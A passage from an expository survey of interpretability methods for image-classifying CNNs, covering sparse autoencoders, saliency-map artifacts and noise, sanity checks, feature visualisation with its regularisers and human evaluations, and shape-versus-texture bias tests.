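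The first unit responds equally to wheels and fur, so its response looks ambiguous when viewed alone. The two units together, however, represent both features clearly. Some researchers also use superposition to explain adversarial perturbations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Let x be the list of all units' activations at one position in the image. The autoencoder approximates it as

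x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i,

where b is a fixed offset, d_i is the combination of units that belongs to feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present. It has more features than x has units. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty λ·Σ_i f_i(x), which pushes most f_i to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each position with a few features.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers or blocks of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise contributed to several recognisable features, including brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Another unit responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into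 a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 provided a more systematic test, because earlier work had measured how each one responds to drawn curves of different directions and radii. No unit responded to curves in certain directions. Gorton found features that filled several of these gaps, which showed that the network was detecting those curves even though no single unit did.

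The features an autoencoder finds also depend heavily on its settings. For one unit that responds to curves in two very different directions, the autoencoder found two single-curve features plus a third that still responded to both directions. With a larger penalty λ, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This trend fits Gorton's suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder. But a larger penalty also favours simple descriptions by design, so the trend doesn't prove that the network itself treats the curves separately.

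Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents chosen examples rather than a count of how many features make sense. For the later layers, she had trained on only one branch of the network at a time, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. When she later trained on all branches together, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight on the branch in question, and many features seemed spread across several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features active instead of applying a penalty. It also reports examples of superposition across layers and concludes that understanding the whole network will require automated methods.

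These results show that a confusing unit can be part of a clear feature, but they don't show that every confusing unit is. They also don't rule out artifacts, because a sparse autoencoder could recover an artifact as readily as a curve.

### Checkerboards from stride and pooling

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, computed one for a photograph of a gazelle and got scattered bright dots that only roughly followed the animal. They noted that the dots might mark pixels the network depends on, or might come from using the gradient to measure importance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled. However, part of the noise is known to come from the way CNNs shrink their feature maps.

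Consider a filter 3 pixels wide with a stride of 2. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Away from the borders, odd-numbered pixels fall under the filter twice and even-numbered ones once. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the filter covers each pixel 1, 2 or 4 times. If all weights are 1 and the score rises by 1 with each output, the gradient at a pixel equals its count. For rows and columns 2 to 6, that gives:

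```
1 2 1 2 1
2 4 2 4 2
1 2 1 2 1
2 4 2 4 2
1 2 1 2 1
```

The pixel values play no part in this calculation. A blank wall and an owl would produce the same checkerboard.

Learned weights could even out the pattern. In one dimension, with a stride of 2, each even-numbered pixel is covered only by the middle weight and each odd-numbered pixel by both outer weights, so the filter (1, 2, 1) gives a gradient of 2 everywhere. But the usual training loss doesn't specifically encourage such weights. If a filter's width is a multiple of its stride, it covers every pixel equally often, but the gradient can still be uneven. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. It covers every pixel once, but one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1. An extreme case is a 1×1 filter with a stride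 of 2, which both ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) points out that such a filter passes a gradient to only a quarter of its input positions.

Max pooling also makes gradients patchy. If a window contains 5, 4, 4 and 3, only the 5 affects the output, so it receives the whole gradient and the rest receive none. Average pooling would give each value a quarter of the gradient. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the high spatial frequencies in the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump at every max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture is enough to produce it. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies.

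Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether these high frequencies matter. A gradient is supposed to predict how the score changes when the image changes slightly, and gradients with their high frequencies removed did this almost as well as the originals. This suggests that much of the visible speckle carries little information about how the network responds to ordinary small changes.

A network can also work without much of the checkerboard. Herdt and colleagues replaced most of the stride-2 filters with a smoother way of shrinking the feature maps, and trained the replacements to imitate the original outputs. A ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and its saliency maps became smoother. But the new saliency maps did worse on one test, because deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance lowered the class score more slowly than in the original network.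 Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original may rely on fewer pixels, because its strides make some pixels count more than others. If so, the checkerboard reveals nothing about the owl but does show that the network treats pixels unevenly.

### Gradients that change between near-identical images

Gradients can also change abruptly between images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues added slight random noise to one photograph in small steps. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image correctly. Yet the gradient for a single pixel, measured as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image, varied widely.

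ReLU makes such swings possible. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and its gradient jumps when one does. For example, a score might rise by 0.2 per unit of brightness overall, with a tiny zigzag on top whose slope alternates between +1 and −1 every 0.01 units. The gradient then alternates between 1.2 and −0.8. It is correct at any single point but poorly predicts how the score changes over a larger distance.

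Gradients at nearby inputs become less alike as a network gets deeper, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 units per layer and random weights, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which they are unrelated.

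The gradient is a sum over all paths through the units that are switched on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs switches on half the units in a layer, and that a quarter are on for both. A unit that is on for one input then has a chance of ¼ ÷ ½ = ½ of being on for the other. Both inputs use the same path only if this holds at every layer, so after L layers the correlation between their gradients is

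(½)^L.

At 10 layers, the correlation is about 0.001. In a ResNet with BatchNorm, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory gives 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how strongly each layer's output is scaled relative to the signal that skips the layer.

The proof covers fully connected networks, but experiments with CNNs of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so these numbers do not describe a trained classifier. The numbers measure how the gradient differs between inputs, not how it varies across the pixels of one map. Still, the results show that a gradient can look like white noise when the input contains no noise.

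### What SmoothGrad averages away

Smilkov and colleagues proposed to deal with unstable gradients by averaging them. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the saliency map, and repeats this n times:

smoothed map = (1/n) · Σ_k M(x + ε_k),

where M(x) is the ordinary map for image x and each ε_k is a fresh draw of noise. In the zigzag example, the slopes of 1.2 and −0.8 average out to 0.2, the overall trend. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

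Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image removes the part that depends on the exact pixel values. It should also spread out the effect of max pooling, since a different pixel may hold the maximum in each copy. It can't remove a checkerboard that comes from the strides alone, because the checkerboard stays in the same place in every copy.

Noise of 10% to 20% is easy to see, whereas the gradient swings that motivated SmoothGrad occurred between images that looked identical. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes the network's average behaviour on noisy versions of a photograph, which may differ from its behaviour on the photograph itself. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that the method adds terms that depend on higher derivatives rather than smoothing the gradient. For a score of x³ at x = 1, the gradient is 3, and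 noise with standard deviation σ raises the average gradient to 3 + 3σ². This example shows that the average can differ from the original gradient, but the formula requires higher derivatives that describe the function over the whole range of the noise. In a ReLU network those derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the average changes because the gradient jumps between linear pieces.

The main evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they inspected 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that a map's appearance depends on how it is displayed. A few pixels have such large gradients that the map may look almost black unless the software caps the top 1% of values. Multiplying the gradient by the image, as some methods do, makes maps sharper, but an edge in the photograph can then appear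 in the map even if the gradient has no edge there.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Some of the noise comes from randomness in training. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each with different random starting weights and a different image order. Their accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their saliency maps for the same photograph often differed greatly. For one picture of a golf ball, the areas highlighted in individual networks' maps had almost no overlap.

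To measure this, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gradient at each pixel over the 30 networks. They then took the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels, for μ and for σ, and divided the first by the second to get the signal-to-noise ratio. For a single pixel with gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0 in four networks, the mean is 1, the standard deviation 1.58 and the ratio 0.63. The average ratio for the 30 ResNets was 0.59, so the part of the gradient that varied by chance was about 70% larger than the part the networks shared.

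More elaborate methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. SHAP estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the score. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late feature map instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser but smoother picture.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
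|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SmoothGrad barely helps here because it averages over versions of the image, while the differences are between networks. Its ratios come from only 50 images per collection, so small differences in that row mean little. Only Grad-CAM gave ratios above 1, and even its maps sometimes differed enough to suggest different explanations.

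In smaller tests on pictures of clothing, wider networks had higher ratios, while deeper networks and those with ReLU or max pooling had lower ones. Starting all copies of a ResNet18 from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random choices made during training also cause variation.

Averaging the maps of many networks reduces this kind of noise. The variation shrinks by the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, but it requires training all 30. Averaging also hides real differences. Woerl and colleagues think the maps vary partly because individual networks focus on different features of the same class. One network may rely on a dog's ears and another on its nose, and each map could be accurate for its own network.

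### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

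Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced clean outlines of the object that hardly changed when the weights were randomized. These outlines looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which has no training. The noisy gradient maps were therefore a better guide to the network than the clean outlines, which mostly reflected the photograph.

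Integrated gradients fell in between. Its maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. The shape survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. Someone who looked only at the absolute values could have mistaken a random network's map for a real explanation.

Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it marks the right pixels. Failing them may also be inconclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Almost any method, however, will highlight a single object on a plain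 background.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether saliency maps can reveal that a network relies on an artifact. They trained CNNs to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

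The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured the chance that a network rates a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image. For these networks, it was 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and label as the training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

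The saliency maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five methods and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

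Part of the explanation is that the watermark brightens the image, and methods that multiply by the pixel value give more weight to bright pixels. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the networks performed as well as before, but two of the five methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. A third, integrated gradients, did so in two of the three training settings. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

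Some of the importance given to uninformative watermarks may be justified, because a network trained on the balanced version may need to detect the watermark to discount it. Networks trained without watermarks also performed worse on the balanced test images, falling from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the maps, which were the part of integrated gradients most sensitive to learning in Adebayo's tests. They also did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the methods that had done best in those tests. Their result applies to five popular methods with default settings on one type of CNN. In that setting, it undermines the common argument that a network has learned to use a watermark as a shortcut because the watermark lights up in a saliency map, which is only weak evidence.

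*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that, in trials with people, saliency maps were enough for users to spot biases in simple cases but of little use for understanding networks in complex ones.

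## Images synthesised to excite a single unit

A saliency map shows how a network responds to one photograph. To learn what a unit responds to in general, researchers can look for the photographs that excite it most, or they can have a program draw an image that excites it. The second method is called activation maximisation, or feature visualisation. The same unit can yield colourful static or a recognisable patch of fur, depending on the program's settings.

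### Climbing the gradient from noise

Activation maximisation works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It starts from an image of random noise and repeats three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the unit's response.
2. Use backpropagation to find how fast the response would change with each pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response.

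*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as a formula:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, a(x) the unit's response and η the step size. The process climbs towards a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, though a very different image might excite the unit more.

Most versions also subtract a penalty. They look for the image that maximises

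a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural by some measure, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ = 0, only the response counts.

The response to maximise can be a single number in a feature map, the average over the whole map, or the score of a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly used the average. For classes, they got better pictures by maximising the raw score than the softmax probability. The usual explanation is that a program can raise the probability of "owl" by lowering the scores of all other classes, without drawing an owl.

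### Why the unpenalised image is noise

Without a penalty, the method produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the unit. Olah and colleagues found that tuning the step size did not help. When they ran the process long enough, some of what the unit detects in real images appeared, but the noise still dominated. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same problem, and both works compare the noise to adversarial perturbations.

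A unit that responds to just two wave patterns shows how this happens. Let L be the amplitude of a coarse wave in the image and H the amplitude of a fine one, and let the unit weight them equally:

response = L + H.

Photographs contain much more coarse variation than fine variation. Suppose that in a typical photograph the coarse wave has amplitude L = 50 and the fine wave has amplitude H = 1. The response is then 51, and the fine wave supplies about 2% of it.

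Now suppose the program draws an image. The response rises equally fast with L and with H, so each step adds the same amount to both. When the drawn image has the same sum of squared amplitudes as the photograph, L and H are both about 35.4. The response is then 70.7, compared with 51 for the photograph, and half of it comes from the fine wave.

The synthesised image correctly shows that the unit is as sensitive to the fine wave as to the coarse one. But removing the fine wave from the photograph would only lower the response from 51 to 50, because ordinary images contain very little of it. How much a network relies on a pattern depends on both how strongly its units weight the pattern and how much of it the images contain, and activation maximisation reflects only the weighting.

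Real images contain many more than two waves, and most of them are fine-grained. Only a quarter of the wave patterns in a square image vary at less than half the maximum rate both across and down, so a gradient spread evenly over all patterns would put three quarters of the synthesised image's energy into the finer ones. Strided convolutions and pooling also leave checkerboard patterns in the gradients, which add to the noise. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns an important cause, but say that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

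### Remedies and what they assume

**Smoothness penalties** make fine detail expensive. A common one, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. In the two-wave example, a penalty could count the fine wave's squared amplitude 50 times as heavily as the coarse wave's:

L + H − 0.01 · (L² + 50H²).

The maximum is at L = 50 and H = 1, the same proportions as in the photograph. The penalty is based on the assumption that the unit does not detect fine detail. This is often false, because units often detect sharp edges, which the penalty also suppresses. Some researchers therefore use a filter that blurs flat areas but keeps edges.

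**Random jitter** shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that excite the unit in many versions can build up. In a pattern of alternating light and dark columns, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark. This changes the response at a fixed position from 1 to −1, and the two cancel on average. A wave 32 pixels long keeps 98% of its response after the same shift. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again. This method assumes that the unit still responds to its feature after such changes. That might not be true of a unit tuned to lines exactly eight pixels apart, as in the JPEG grid, because rescaling and rotation disturb the spacing.

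**Optimisation in Fourier space** changes the strengths of waves instead of the values of pixels. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that equal settings give natural proportions. In the example, L = 50u and H = v, and the program adjusts u and v. The response is then 50u + v. A step size of 0.01 raises u by 0.5 and v by 0.01, which raises L by 25 and H by only 0.01. (They used Adam, an optimiser that evens out step sizes, which would reduce this ratio from 2,500 to about 50.) The method favours natural proportions but doesn't enforce them, so fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps increasing it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

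**Fixed natural magnitudes** do keep the waves in their natural proportions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and lets the program change only the phases. In the example, L stays at 50 and H at 1, so the fine wave supplies at most about 2%.

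This method, known as MACO, addresses a failure of the Fourier method on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to draw images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a transformer, and these had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They did not see this with older CNNs such as VGG. MACO needs only two random changes to the image, cropping and added noise, compared with about ten for the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase, but a network may be sensitive to magnitudes that people ignore.

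### Adversarially trained networks

Some networks produce fairly clean images without any of these remedies. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common after adversarial training, which means training a network on images perturbed to mislead it.

The two-wave example suggests why. An adversary that can change each amplitude by up to 2 can turn the fine wave from 1 into −1, so the network can no longer rely on that wave. The same change only reduces the coarse wave from 50 to 48. Training on such images should reduce the weight of the fine wave. If that weight drops to 0.02, plain gradient ascent raises H only 1/50 as fast as L, and the drawn image has natural proportions without a penalty.

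The clean pictures in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) do reflect the network they were made from, but most people use a different kind. The paper mainly uses an adversarially trained ResNet50 for its illustrations, because pictures from standard networks are often hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues suspect that standard networks rely on features that people can't understand. The adversarially trained network classified 61.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 74.0% for the standard one. We can learn little from its pictures about what the standard network uses to get those extra 13 points.

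Images synthesised for adversarially trained networks are still far from natural. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small CNN to tell photographs from images synthesised for a standard InceptionV1. It was also 99.2% accurate when the synthesised images came from an adversarially trained ResNet50. Synthesised images usually excite units of standard networks far more than any photograph does. The adversarially trained network's responses were closer to normal, and some of its units responded slightly more strongly to certain photographs than to the synthesised images.

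### Does a clean picture show the network or the penalty?

A smoothness penalty can hide what a unit relies on. Suppose another unit weights the fine wave ten times as heavily as the coarse one, so its response is L + 10H. With the same penalty, the best image has L = 50 and H = 10. This image looks smooth because the fine wave has only a fifth of the coarse wave's amplitude, but the fine wave contributes 100 of the unit's total response of 150. Someone who judged the unit by this image would wrongly conclude that it mainly detects the coarse wave.

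Fel and colleagues measured how much the remedies reduce the response in FlexiViT, a transformer. Images from the Fourier method reached an average class score of 3.2 with random transformations and 12.4 without them. With MACO, the score was 5.1, and it rose to 11.7 after they removed the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas. The more natural images therefore excited the class output much less than the network allows. Photographs don't reach the highest scores either, so the lower scores don't make these images wrong, but the images show only what excites the unit most among fairly natural images.

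Standard measures of image quality mostly assess how natural an image looks. Fel and colleagues tested images synthesised for one network on six others and counted how often those networks recognised the intended class. For images synthesised for a ResNet, the rates were 82% to 97% with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier method. This is good evidence that MACO produces features that many networks associate with the class. The test can't show that the images capture what is peculiar to the original network, and an image that revealed a quirk, such as sensitivity to one camera's noise, would probably score lower. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature.

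Stronger constraints on the image make it harder to tell what the classifier under study has learned. Some methods draw images with a generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results are the most photorealistic, but nobody can tell whether a detail comes from the generator or from the classifier. If the generator always puts grass under cows, the picture will contain grass even if the classifier ignores it.

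*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists bias from hand-designed penalties as an open problem and proposes a method called EnergyDPS to avoid it. Any method that turns random noise into a recognisable picture must assume something about images. A practical check is to synthesise images for the same unit under several penalties and trust only the features they share, though this would miss any feature that all the penalties suppress.

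### Different routes through the network

If a synthesised image of an owl shows how a network recognises owls, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of owls. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to synthesise ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes, optimising each image to maximise the class score. They used class outputs because, unlike a hidden unit, a class output has a known target.

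At each layer, they ranked the activations for a synthesised image and for a photograph of the same class, and computed the correlation between the rankings. They did the same for pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes, and used these to set the scale:

similarity = (s_synth − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_synth, s_same and s_diff are the average correlations for the three kinds of pair. A value of 1 means that a synthesised owl resembles a photographed owl as much as another photographed owl does, and 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photographed pizza does. For instance, correlations of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20 give a similarity of 0.1.

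The similarity was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low values are expected in the earliest layers, since a good drawing may have different colours and textures from a photograph, but they continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The later rise is weaker evidence than it seems that the network processes synthesised images and photographs in the same way, because the synthesis procedure is designed to raise a score at the end of the network.

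Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, pairs of photographs from the same class still had more similar activations than synthesised images and ImageNet photographs did. The difference is therefore not explained simply by the synthesised images being unusual.

They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports a strong warning about this network and this method, but the conclusion is broader than the test. The comparison covers all activations in a layer, including many that may have no effect on the class score, and it did not include pictures of hidden units or pictures made with MACO. The two-wave unit shows how such a result can arise. Both the photograph and the drawing excite the unit, but nearly all of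 its response to the photograph comes from the coarse wave, while half of its response to the drawing comes from the fine one.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything while its accuracy on photographs stays nearly the same. They therefore advise against relying on the method to audit a network that someone else has trained.

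### What a maximum can't tell

Even a perfect picture of what excites a unit most is a poor guide to its response to other images. For example, two units might respond to the brightness of a single pixel, which ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white. Both respond with 0 to black and 1 to white, and their responses never fall as brightness rises. However, the first unit's response stays below 0.01 until the brightness reaches 0.9, while the second's reaches 0.99 at a brightness of 0.1. Feature visualisation produces the same two pictures for both units, a white pixel for the maximum and a black one for the minimum, even though at medium grey the first unit is almost inactive and the second is almost fully active.

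Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. Guessing the midpoint of the two responses for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. No other method based on this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the function from image to response is known to be a neural network or piecewise linear. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees are possible for a few very simple functions, and partly for functions that change slowly enough. Adversarial training encourages slower change, which is another reason to expect more informative pictures from networks trained that way.

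The proof also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, because they too show only what produces its highest activations. However, it concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained units behave this way, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. Experiments are needed to determine whether the pictures help in practice.

### Tests with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the responses of units in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then tried to pick which of two new photographs strongly excited it. The references were either synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues or taken from ImageNet. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, and people without references did little better.

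| Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

The synthesised images clearly helped, but photographs helped more, and people answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing new photographs from the top and bottom of each unit's range, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

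The task also favours photographs because it can reward a mistaken idea of what a unit detects, which matters when the question is about artifacts. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the photographs that excite it most strongly usually show cows. Someone who mistakes it for a cow detector will still choose correctly most of the time, because cows and grass also tend to appear together in the new photographs. Olah and colleagues recommend synthesised images for this situation, since optimisation should separate what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it.

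Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim in *How well do feature visualizations support causal understanding of CNN activations?* (2021). According to Geirhos and colleagues, Zimmermann's team found no evidence that synthesised images gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives did. Fel and colleagues later gave 174 participants the same kind of task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. This requires knowing which part of the photograph matters to the unit. The units were class outputs of two CNNs and a transformer. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen images from the older method. Those who had seen the older images did not do significantly better than people who had seen none.

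The MACO result is encouraging, but class outputs are easier to picture than most hidden units, and the comparison did not include photographs as references. It is therefore unclear whether MACO images would beat good examples from the dataset.

Bigger networks are not necessarily easier to understand, according to another study by Zimmermann and colleagues, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023). Geirhos and colleagues used that study's data on 84 units of InceptionV1 to look for signs that a unit will be easy to interpret. People tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of optimisation, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and the human score. The straightness of the whole optimisation path showed no such link, so they call the evidence preliminary.

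### What the method is good for

Synthesised images are most useful for suggesting what a unit detects, which researchers can then check against photographs. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 whose synthesised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly detects the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. However, the added term can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, to make the images differ.

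Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post that accompanied this work, uses pictures of many units to argue that InceptionV1 goes from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Borowski's participants were accurate across most layers, which gives some support to the idea that the pictures are informative at each stage. The comparison of routes calls into question whether photographs pass through the same sequence, and the participants' accuracy doesn't show that they do.

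Recent work extends the method beyond single units. *SALVE* (2025) synthesises images for features found by a sparse autoencoder, using smoothness penalties and random transformations. Using these features could help where single units respond to several unrelated things. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise what the units behind a prediction have in common. In *Probing the Probes*, the images synthesised for combinations of units that represent concepts such as "boat" were consistent with the photographs that best matched those concepts.

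Neuroscientists can test whether images synthesised using a network also excite the brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used a network's responses to predict activity in the human visual cortex, then synthesised images meant to raise activity in chosen areas. It reports that the method can characterise and change the responses that a brain scanner measures. Such results show that the images can contain patterns that also affect the brain, although the results depend on how well the network models it.

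The pictures can also point to possible shortcuts, but a network that combines thousands of features can be hard to predict even when someone has a picture of each one. Wong and colleagues replaced the classifier at the end of a ResNet50 with one that uses about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. They showed people visualisations of five features for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the network would rate highest for it. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the simpler classifier and 36% with the original, where guessing gives 33%.

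For the class "quill", the pictures suggested that the simpler classifier used a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. The bottle is a plausible shortcut, since people often photograph quills next to ink. Testing whether the network depends on it would require removing the bottle from the photographs and measuring how far the score for "quill" falls.

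## Removing shape, texture and pixels from test images

Removing the bottle from the quill photographs would test a single cue. Researchers can also test a whole kind of information, such as colour or texture, by removing it from every test image and measuring how much accuracy the trained network loses, without retraining it. They often report relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. A network that gets 90% of the originals right and 72% of the grey versions has a relative accuracy of 0.8 without colour.

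A network may use information even if removing it barely lowers accuracy. Suppose a network answers "zebra" if it finds either stripes or a horse-like outline. It will still classify a zebra correctly if only one of these is removed, but not if both are. A large drop in accuracy can also mislead, because the alteration may add something to the image that causes errors.

### Cats with elephant skin

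In the 2010s, most researchers assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into the shapes of objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings, which people recognised much better than four CNNs did. But they pointed out that a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing simply because drawings are new to it. They therefore made images that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

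They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. All four networks classified all of these correctly. They then combined pairs by style transfer, a method that adjusts an image until a network's responses to it match two targets. The first target is the feature maps of the object photograph, position by position, which preserves the shape. The second is a set of sums over the feature maps of the texture picture. For two maps a and b, the sum is

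G_ab = Σ_p a_p · b_p,

where p runs over all positions. If a map for stripes reads (2, 0, 1, 0) and a map for brown reads (1, 0, 3, 0), the sum is 2 + 3 = 5. Rearranging the positions of both maps in the same way leaves it at 5. The sum records that stripes and brown occur together, but not where.

This gave 1,280 images, of which 80 had a shape and texture from the same category and did not count. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score was the shape bias,

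shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

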